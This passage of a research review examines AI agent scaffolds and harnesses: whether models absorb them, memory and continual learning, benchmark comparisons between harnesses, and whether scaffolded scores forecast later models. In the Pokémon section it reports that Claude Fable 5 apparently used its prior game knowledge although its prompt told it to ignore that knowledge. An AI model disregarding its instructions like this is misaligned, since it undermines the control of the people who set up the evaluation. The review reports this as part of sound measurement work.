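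The same pattern appeared with an ordinary language model. Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, solved about 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems in one attempt. With the scaffold, it wrote up to 64 solutions and merged them in groups of four until one remained, which took up to 85 calls (64 + 16 + 4 + 1) and raised accuracy to 43.6%. Student models of the same size, trained to write the whole process in one response, reached about 36% at best and did much worse when the process had three levels of merging. Letting the training adjust more of the weights added only a couple of percentage points. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap with the scaffold.

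Gai and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the students' limited capacity. The theorem can't establish that, because the students wrote out long searches and weren't restricted to a short chain of thought. The bracket and Sokoban students also worked without the scaffold's verifier, which in some versions was always right, so part of what they lacked was outside information. The 4-billion-parameter model was probably already better at mathematics. All the students learned by imitating finished records, whereas Zhao and colleagues' legal model learned from corrections to its own text and outperformed its scaffold at the same size. But that scaffold made only a few calls, which fits the finding that simpler scaffolds are easier to absorb.

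Some scaffolds also produce records that are too long to learn from in this way. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for writing proofs, improves from 40.0% to 56.9% on an olympiad benchmark when its scaffold repeatedly merges and compares drafts. One run generates about 1.5 million tokens. Gai and colleagues found no clear gain from shorter versions of the merging method with five to seven calls. A version with 40 calls helped, but its record was more than five times as long as the model's context window.

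A failed attempt to train a scaffold into the model it runs on is therefore weak evidence about later models. A successor that is larger or can reason for longer may be able to learn to do the search itself, even if the current model can't. But developers can also run a bigger search with the successor, so models may continue to perform better with this kind of scaffold than without it.

### Whether scaffolds are permanent

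Chase, who runs the agent software company LangChain, rejects the idea that models will gradually absorb their scaffolds. Chase argues that much of the scaffolding from 2023 is no longer needed, but other kinds have replaced it. In Chase's view, there will always be software around an agent, because an agent is by definition a model that interacts with tools and data. Chase's main evidence is the leaked source code of Claude Code, whose 512,000 lines suggest that even a leading model developer is investing heavily in its scaffold.

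McAteer's description of models absorbing the harness into their weights suggests the opposite, as does the SWE-agent team's decision to drop most of its special tools. Anthropic's account supports both views. The company calls the context resets that Opus 4.5 no longer needed "dead weight", but it expects Claude to keep needing a place to run code and a record of its session. Anthropic has also added scaffolding because models improved. It originally used a single container partly because earlier models couldn't manage several workspaces at once. Newer models can, so the service now connects one agent to many workspaces.

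Chase is right that an agent will always need some software, but that is true by definition and doesn't show how much the software improves the results. The length of Claude Code doesn't show this either, since a commercial product needs a lot of code for its interface and permissions. The 100-line loop that resolved over 74% of SWE-bench Verified is better evidence of what a model needs to do the work. The parts of a scaffold that run code and enforce limits look permanent, while those that tell the model how to approach its task have been shrinking, at least on tasks that models now do well.

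Chase thinks that people who say models will absorb the scaffold really mean that model providers will move it behind their own APIs. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, produces encrypted compaction summaries that don't work with other companies' models. A function behind an API is in neither the weights nor the customer's scaffold, but to the customer the move can look just like absorption, because their own scaffold gets smaller. LangChain offers a rival open harness, so Chase has a commercial interest in the warning, but the distinction is still useful.

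### Memory as the disputed case

An agent in 2026 can use information from past sessions because a program saves notes or transcripts and puts some of them in the prompt. Chase considers this one of the scaffold's main jobs. The alternative is for the model to learn from experience by changing its weights, and researchers disagree about how close that is.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, sets out the dispute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of such learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as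 largely static.

Much of the difficulty comes from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older abilities. A model has to stay good at every task it has learned, even though the data for earlier tasks may no longer be available. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys some partial remedies. Researchers updated models of up to 10 billion parameters with almost no loss on earlier material by mixing a little old text in with the new. Some apparent forgetting is also recoverable, because the model retains the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

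*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), from Google, describes one of the more ambitious attempts to move memory into the weights. The method alternates normal use with offline training. During this training, the model activates some new parameters and learns to use them to reproduce what it previously knew only from its context. It then generates practice material from the new knowledge and trains on that too, a step the researchers call dreaming.

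In one test, a model trained on 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without seeing them again. It scored 31.9% before training, 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.2% with the full method, or 36.2% without dreaming. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on self-generated material, had reached 43.2%. The gains are real, but the model still missed more than half of the questions, even though the passages contained all the answers. Searching the text would be much simpler for a collection of that size. The experiments also used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer where a standard model was named.

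*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, including rewritten prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model learned three unrelated skills in turn: using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. One prompt-rewriting method raised the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Fine-tuning by self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above where they started.

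The methods ranked differently when the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GRPO adapted best, while self-distillation was slow to replace outdated facts. The paper concludes that prompts alone are usually insufficient and that some adaptation has to happen in the weights. Its case is stronger for skills than for facts, because none of the eight methods let the model look anything up. A model with access to the current Wikipedia page wouldn't need to memorise the change.

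Tablan and colleagues tested memory without changing the weights. Their agents handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule for future use. With Mistral Large, an open model, telling the agent only whether it was right or wrong raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. Also giving it the correct sequence of actions after a failure raised the rate to 2.6 times that baseline. With Claude Sonnet 5, such corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

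These results probably overstate how much the agents would improve in ordinary work. The experiment repeated each request unchanged, so an agent that had been given the answer mainly had to find it again. The researchers also work for a company that sells the memory system. But the experiment showed that written memory has the clear advantage of being usable by another model. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from the rules Claude had written, and Claude gained 6.6 from Mistral's. Knowledge in the weights doesn't transfer so easily when a developer switches models.

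Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set a harder test, with related problems instead of repeated ones.

For example, an agent might answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose columns have obscure names, with a budget of 15 queries for each. An agent that learns the layout should need fewer queries as it goes on, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong. The benchmark has six tasks of this general kind, and it measures learning as

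gain = (score with history − score without history) / (maximum score − score without history)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its entire history left in the context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. ACE, a more elaborate system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback revealed them.

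Other work finds that stored memory is unreliable. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found that none worked well everywhere, though memory helped most on hard tasks and when the current context wasn't enough. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a model repeatedly rewrote its stored notes. The notes helped at first, but with continued rewriting the agent eventually did worse than it would have with no memory. Keeping memory outside the weights therefore doesn't solve the problem of deciding what to keep and when to discard it.

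Better models may ease that problem without updating their weights during use. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes will become much more useful as developers train models to write and use them. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that very long contexts could serve some of the same purposes, and estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. Keeping the plain history in context worked well in Asawa and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with this view, but the method works only while the history fits in the context window.

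The startup Engram wants to train each team's knowledge into the weights of a separate model, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Separate weights would avoid exposing one customer's information to another, and they might suit the habits and judgement that a long-serving employee picks up. They are less suited to exact records, because a team can inspect, correct or delete an entry in a file much more easily than something a network has learned.

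Continual training would also make the model harder to test. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted by Transformer, warns that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Cursor reruns its tests before each new version of Composer, but the tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle.

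## How much scaffolds still add to current models

A scaffold gain is a difference between two scores, so its size depends on the baseline. Almost any scaffold looks valuable next to a model that has to write a patch without opening a file or running a test. Most studies from 2026 use a stricter baseline by giving the model tools in both conditions. They compare a complete harness with either another complete harness or a bare loop.

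Published results seem to conflict on how much scaffolds still add to current models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed leaderboard data on 18 models and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores at a given price than the choice of model did. *How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, found a gap of 39 points between two harnesses running the same model. But Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of at most eight points, and Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found average differences of about one point. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness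 did.

| Study | What it compares, with the model fixed | Tasks | Runs of each combination | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scaffolds mostly built for one benchmark, against a general-purpose one | Several benchmarks | Leaderboard entries | Up to 100 times the cost for the same accuracy |
| Yao and colleagues | Seven full harnesses | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth |
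| Vats and Golev | Three full harnesses | 50 | 1 | 0 to 8 points |
| Arjmandi | The developer's own harness, against a generic full harness | 80 | 2 | −1.25 and +1.25 points |
| Liu and Han | Two full harnesses and a bare loop | 45 hard, 445 others | 1 to 3 | Mostly within 5 points on the larger set |

### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the conflict comes from random variation between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent's bare loop, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat typically changed the pass-or-fail outcome on 13% of the issues. Changing the harness also changed 13% of outcomes, while changing the model changed 26%.

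With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set of issues. In a second round, the bare loop came 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. Liu and Han estimate that one run over 445 issues can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. For comparison, Zhipu AI advertises that its own harness leads Claude Code by 2.4 points.

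*Harness-Bench* tests everyday office and software work, using a program to check the files the agent leaves behind. It ran each combination once. Even if the seven harnesses were equally good, the best score would usually be a few points above the worst, so some of the 5.0 to 9.5 points is probably chance. The benchmark's first version, from May 2026, had only 106 tasks, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026), and its six harnesses spanned 23.8 points when averaged over a pool of models. In the October version, the seven harnesses' averages run from 59.7 to 66.3. The tasks and models changed between versions, so it is hard to say why the spread shrank.

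The largest gaps mostly come from a mismatch between one model and one harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, because the model can do that through the shell. In the sessions Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and 68 of them were to "read" or "read_file". Other models used the shell. In Liu and Han's tests, the same Qwen model did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. It often hit the length limit for a single response, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt the model to continue. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement could be due to chance.

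A harness can also score low because it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The same comparison produced another widely quoted result, that the choice of harness moves scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

Because the mismatches differ from model to model, they tend to cancel out in an average. OpenCode was the worst of Liu and Han's three harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat the bare loop by 14 points on the hard issues. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, and neither harness was consistently better. On Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Code and the bare loop differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models, give or take about one point. This is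 good evidence that, on average, a full product adds close to nothing to a bare loop on ordinary software issues.

Effects can cancel within one model too. Arjmandi compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with deepagents, a full harness that works with any company's model, on private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its native harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. The intervals are wide, from −10.0 to +7.5 for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so either harness could have an advantage of several points. Opus did 9.0 points worse in its native harness on the 61 tasks from real codebases, but 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and treats it as a pattern to test again. Each run was also limited to 20 minutes. Opus reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs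 with deepagents and only once with its native harness, so deepagents might have done better with more time.

Gundlach and colleagues get larger effects partly because their scaffolds differ more. Their baseline is a general-purpose scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python, while most of the alternatives are designed for the benchmark being tested. They say that their results are relative to this baseline, and that many of the same scaffolds would show far larger gains over a baseline with no tool calls. The share of variation that scaffolds explain also depends on how much the models in the sample differ. In Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

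The models in the leaderboard data are also older, and include o3, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5. Of these, GPT-5 still seems to have gained a lot from a fuller harness on some tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score as 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex. These scores come from leaderboard submissions, not a controlled test.

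### Differences in cost

Harnesses differ more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although that figure is doubtful.

Most of the 40-fold gap may come from how tokens were counted. The figures for Goose imply only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. That seems too low, because a model normally rereads the whole session at every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each step. Vats and Golev accepted the total that Goose reported, though they acknowledged that harnesses may count tokens differently. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose.

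Arjmandi had a similar problem and had to withdraw the cost comparisons in the first version of the paper, because the study's records mistakenly counted cached tokens twice for the generic harness. After the correction, the generic harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Some of Opus's usage went unrecorded, so even the direction of that difference is uncertain.

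Liu and Han's cost figures are probably the most reliable, because they are calculated from each run's own tokens. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved issues. A leaner harness isn't always cheaper. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in the bare loop, where it needed 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

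### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

If models are absorbing scaffolds, stronger models' scores should drop less when they move to a simpler scaffold. Ramp, a business-software company, tested this by running models on software tasks, both in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. In November 2026, micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* compared the change in each model's score with its place on Artificial Analysis's general ability index. These are the three models whose scores fell the most and the three whose scores fell the least.

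| Model | Index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across all 13 models, stronger ones tended to lose less in the generic harness. The trend accounts for about 30% of the variation, and one this strong would turn up by chance about 5% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder doesn't fit the trend well. It is about as able as GPT-6.1 Terra on the index, but it lost almost nothing while Terra lost nearly ten points. Losses also differed by developer, as the two Anthropic models lost little, unlike the two OpenAI models. The companies may train their models differently, or OpenAI's harness may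 add more. Thirteen models are too few to separate these explanations from the effect of general ability.

The choice of harness changes which model scores higher. GPT-6.1 Terra beat Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each ran in its native harness, but lost by 10.6 points when both ran in the generic one.

*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a trial by Naresh Jain, found a sharper contrast between a strong model and a weaker one. Jain had coding agents build the same web service ten times under each condition. The service had to handle orders and respond correctly when other systems failed. In the baseline condition, the agent had a detailed brief. The harness added machine-readable specifications, worked examples of the failure cases and instructions for checking the work against them. A separate program then ran 178 tests that the agent had never seen.

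GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten attempts, with or without the harness. Each attempt with the harness used about 10.5 times as many tokens and cost $2.68 instead of $0.41. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts without the harness and 10 of 10 with it, at $0.27 per success. So Luna with the harness was as reliable as Sol without it, and cost a third less. *Fragments* (2026), published on the same software site as Jain's trial, had reported from practical experience that harnesses make weaker models useful and save tokens. Jain's trial supports the first claim but not the second for Sol, which used more tokens with the harness.

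Luna could already do most of the work. Its failed attempts still passed 94.8% of the functional checks, and typical faults were a wrong error code or an unexpected header on a message. The harness made an existing ability reliable, much as reinforcement learning does for reasoning in small models. It also gave Luna information in a more usable form, and the trial can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the checking. Jain tested only one task, and Sol had no room to improve on it, so a harder task might have shown a gain for Sol too.

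This ceiling affects many comparisons. Vals AI lists eight models above 93% on SWE-bench Verified with the bare loop, and a harness could add at most three points to a model that scores 97%. Scores on *Harness-Bench* have more room to rise, since the highest on its general tasks is 73.1. Models with higher averages there still varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Part of this correlation arises because one very bad result both lowers a model's average and raises its variation. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is −0.67. The amount of variation also depends on how success is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in a harness called Hermes.

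A side experiment by Liu and Han is another good sign of absorption. They tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, then without the shell, and then in a release from a year earlier. The model usually solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard issues, and in each test its score stayed within one issue of that range. These scores are well short of perfect, so a ceiling effect can't explain why they barely changed, but 45 issues are too few to rule out a small loss.

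However, a particular model's ability doesn't reliably predict how much its performance depends on the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1 had a lower best score than Opus, but it scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses.

Adding structure to a prompt can also make a model perform worse. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) tested models on 24 small file-handling tasks and varied only the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 95.8% of tasks with a two-line prompt, but on 58.3% when the prompt also set out a four-step process and 66.7% with a stricter six-stage one. With the longer prompts, it tended to break the required output format, perhaps because they led it to explain its work. As the structure increased, one 2-billion-parameter model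 rose from 0% to 58.3% and then fell to 4.2%, while another scored 91.7% throughout. Cho ran each task only once, and the models are older or very small, but the results don't fit a simple rule that weaker models need more scaffolding.

### Dependence on the training harness

A model may perform much worse in a generic harness than in its native one because the native harness supplies something useful, or because the model has learned to rely on it. Reinforcement learning inside one harness rewards whatever works there, which includes general skills, such as checking a file before editing it, but also the use of that harness's tool names, argument order and result format. If the harness never changes during training, training does not push the model to learn the skill separately from these details. The skill is then in the weights, but the model may only use it when the familiar tools are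 present.

Fine-tuning a model on a single harness can make its performance depend much more on which harness it runs in. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on sessions from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. The training improved performance in the harness it used but narrowed the conditions under which the ability appeared.

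Breunig (2026) argues in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* that the leading developers are overfitting their models to their own harnesses. If so, outside harnesses will become less useful with those models. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which customers could have used to undo the overfitting. Breunig's evidence is mostly one developer's struggle to make GPT behave as wanted in an independent harness. Gundlach and colleagues think Anthropic may gain from training Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude. They note that the combination does exceptionally well on one benchmark, but say their data can't show that joint training is the reason.

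Some recent comparisons fit this account. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both did much better on *PolyWorkBench* in Claude Code than in Codex. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which has models build and improve AI agents, two models did better on average in their native harnesses than in the benchmark's own. The paper suggests that native harnesses may suit the models' habits of tool use. But these gaps could also come from a poor connection between a model and a rival's harness, or from the native harness being better for every model.

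Running other companies' models in the same native harness helps to show whether the harness is simply better or the developer's own model depends on it. If the harness is better, all the models should gain from it, but if the developer's model depends on it, that model should gain the most. *Harness-Bench* allows this comparison for Codex, and finds no special advantage for OpenAI's models on its general tasks. Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses by score for each of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, while the two DeepSeek models did best in Codex. Two of the GPT-5.6 models also did best in Codex on the tasks involving images and other media, but there were only 26 of these.

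Liu and Han also found no advantage to running a model in its developer's own harness. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard issues in Claude Code, 37 in the bare loop and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's harness than in the other three. Developers may be avoiding dependence on a single harness by training models in several harnesses or in a very plain one, as the SWE-agent team recommends, but they publish too little to confirm this.

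Training a model in one harness therefore seems to risk making it depend on that harness, but current models don't generally seem to have this dependence. A model that does can appear to lack an ability it has, much as Qwen3.8-27B seemed unable to read files in Goose.

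## Do scaffolded results forecast the next generation of models?

Even when a scaffold adds little to the newest models, its effect on an older one may have shown what was coming. The leading-indicator hypothesis is that if a model reaches some score with an elaborate scaffold, its successor, or the model after that, will reach the same score with a minimal one. Write s(M, S) for the score of model M in scaffold S, and S₀ for a minimal scaffold. For generation N, the hypothesis predicts that

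s(N+1, S₀) ≥ s(N, S), or failing that, s(N+2, S₀) ≥ s(N, S)

Companies release models at irregular intervals, so the lag in months between the two results is usually more useful than the number of generations.

The claim that a scaffolded score forecasts the next model's score is weaker than the claim of absorption, because the newer model can match the score without learning to do anything the scaffold did. Scores on most benchmarks rise anyway, so a scaffolded score is useful as a forecast only if it improves on a prediction from the trend alone. For example, GPT-4's first answers on school maths beat GPT-3.5's score in Huang and colleagues' revision loop, which stopped revising once an answer was correct. If the loop's result had come before GPT-4, it would have counted as a successful forecast, even though the loop's gain came from having the correct answers.

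### Why the hypothesis might hold or fail

A scaffold that mostly coordinates a model's work can succeed only if the model can already do each part of the task at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, but a working scaffold produces successes and written records of how the model reached them, and developers can train on both. They also have a commercial reason to do so when the scaffold is expensive to run.

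The hypothesis should fail when the scaffold supplies something a network can't, such as current facts or laboratory equipment. It may also fail when developers don't train the next model for the task, or when the scaffold runs a search too large for that model to carry out in its chain of thought, as with Gai and colleagues' small student models. If a program can check candidate answers exactly, a high score may come more from the number of candidates than from the model.

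### The cases with dates

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (June 2024), Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle. The scaffold ran them on the examples, and GPT-4o made about 3,000 attempts to repair the 12 most promising. The scaffold then chose the answer by a vote among the outputs of the programs that got every example right. This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles, or 37% without the repairs.

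*Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports that the program search scored 43% on a semi-private set of puzzles, while GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 5%. Some of that gap comes from brute force, because a 2020 program with no language model scored 17%. But Greenblatt notes that choosing among a few thousand random Python programs would not work at all, so GPT-4o must have been proposing programs close to the right ones.

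The next model, o1-preview, fell well short, scoring 18% in September 2024 with the same plain prompt, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Three months later, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% using six samples per puzzle and 87.5% using 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model without that direct training, though it had probably seen some of the public puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

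A released model therefore passed the program search after ten months, at the second generation. In this case, the scaffolded score predicted later results better than the trend in plain scores did. In September 2024, the best plain scores were 14% for Claude 3.5 and 18% for o1-preview, and ARC Prize expected models like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning. However, the lag depends on which scaffold is the starting point. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists a later scaffolded result of 53.6%, and o3 came within a point of that score about four months afterwards.

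Software repair shows a similar lag. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a simple scaffold (a shell, Python and a file editor). The best public scaffold using the same model scored 62.2%. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent's 100-line loop had reached 65% with a newer model. That loop allows 250 steps, while Pimpale and colleagues stopped at 50 messages, so the looser limit may explain some of the improvement over 33%.

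The International Mathematical Olympiad is a poor test of whether scaffolded results forecast the next generation of models, although its results appear to fit the pattern. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 of 42 points after people translated the problems into formal language. A year later, Gemini Deep Think earned 35 on new problems, working in ordinary mathematical prose. But AlphaProof was a specialised system that DeepMind trained to write formal proofs, not a general model inside a removable scaffold. Deep Think wasn't a bare model, because it explored several solutions in parallel.

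### Pokémon with and without help

In 2025, Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the 1990s video game *Pokémon Red*. The model needed an overlay to make sense of the game's graphics and never finished, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished the game that year in 6,470 steps and about seven days, while the company's o3 took over 15 days, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

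In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed*, a remake of the same game, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten it with a vision-only harness by late July.

Anthropic didn't publish its harness, but *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a blogger's attempt to reconstruct it. The earlier harness for Claude 3.7 Sonnet read information from the game's memory and included a navigation tool, a knowledge base and a second copy of Claude to criticise its notes. The reconstruction gives Fable 5 only a screenshot, a tool for pressing buttons and a page of its own notes. Every 20 turns, the harness has the model summarise the session and discards the older history. The model relies on vision alone to see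 the game, but the scaffold still handles part of its memory.

Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The blogger did only one run and stopped it at 2,000 turns, so it confirms only the early part of Anthropic's result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more help and took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

Fable 5 also appears from the logs to have relied partly on what it already knew about Pokémon, though the prompt told it to ignore that knowledge. Early on, it predicted which creature its rival would choose before the choice appeared on screen. It also wrote down the details of an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it. This knowledge may have replaced some of what the old harness supplied, but it would not help with an unfamiliar game. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on the new puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed how the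 harness preserved its memory.

Claude's 2025 run was a bad forecast in the other direction. The model struggled with an elaborate harness, which gave little sign that a successor would finish the game with a simple one 16 months later. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Red* with a harness at most a few months before that.

### How far the pairs can be trusted

| Task | With the fuller scaffold | With a simpler one | Lag | Main weakness of the comparison |
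|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o with program search, 43% (June 2024) | o3 at medium effort, 53% (April 2025) | 10 months | o3 had probably seen some public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3-preview with 1,024 samples, 87.5% (December 2024) | o3 at medium effort, 53% (April 2025) | Not matched after 4 months | The preview had trained on the puzzles |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the best public scaffold, 62.2% (second half of 2024) | Newer model in a 100-line loop, 65% (July 2025) | 7 to 11 months | Models may remember some fixes |
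| Mathematics olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points (July 2024) | Gemini Deep Think, 35 points (July 2025) | 12 months | Specialised system against a parallel one |
| Pokémon, OpenAI | GPT-5 finishes *Red* (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol finishes *FireRed* (by July 2026) | About 11 months | Different versions of a familiar game |
| Pokémon, Anthropic | Opus 4.7 finishes *Red* (2026) | Fable 5 finishes *FireRed* (June 2026) | A few months at most | Different versions of a familiar game |

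In most of these pairs, the simpler setup caught up within about a year. But the pairs are not a fair sample. People remember a scaffolded result when a later model overtakes it, and a scaffold that led to no further progress seldom gets a follow-up. The tests are also famous, which gives developers a reason to train for them. A fair estimate would require listing scaffolded results in advance and then testing later models on every one.

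Some scaffold gains persist in stronger models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant tasks with three scaffolds: a standard loop, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for the leading models. But on the harder tasks it mattered most for the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, whose best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault.

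This is evidence against a simple version of absorption, but it is a weak example of a failed forecast. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which removes one of the main functions developers have trained into recent models. An outside planner may have done planning that the model would have done itself with reasoning on. The standard loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds.

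### Measuring the lead in computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put different improvements on one scale. They covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning data. For each one, they estimated how much more training computation the original model would have needed to do equally well. If a model trained with computation C matches, once improved, an unimproved model trained with C′, then

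compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and several had gains above 20. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model did better on maths problems than a 175-billion-parameter one when a trained verifier chose among 100 of the smaller model's answers. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 26.

One example from Davidson and colleagues comes close to supporting the leading-indicator hypothesis. LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions and reflects on failures, raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval above GPT-4's score with ordinary prompting. They estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5. The scaffold used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a direct answer. But GPT-4 had come out months before LATS, so the result didn't forecast GPT-4's score.

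A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into a rough lead time. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. If nothing else improved, then

lead in months ≈ 9 × log₂(compute-equivalent gain)

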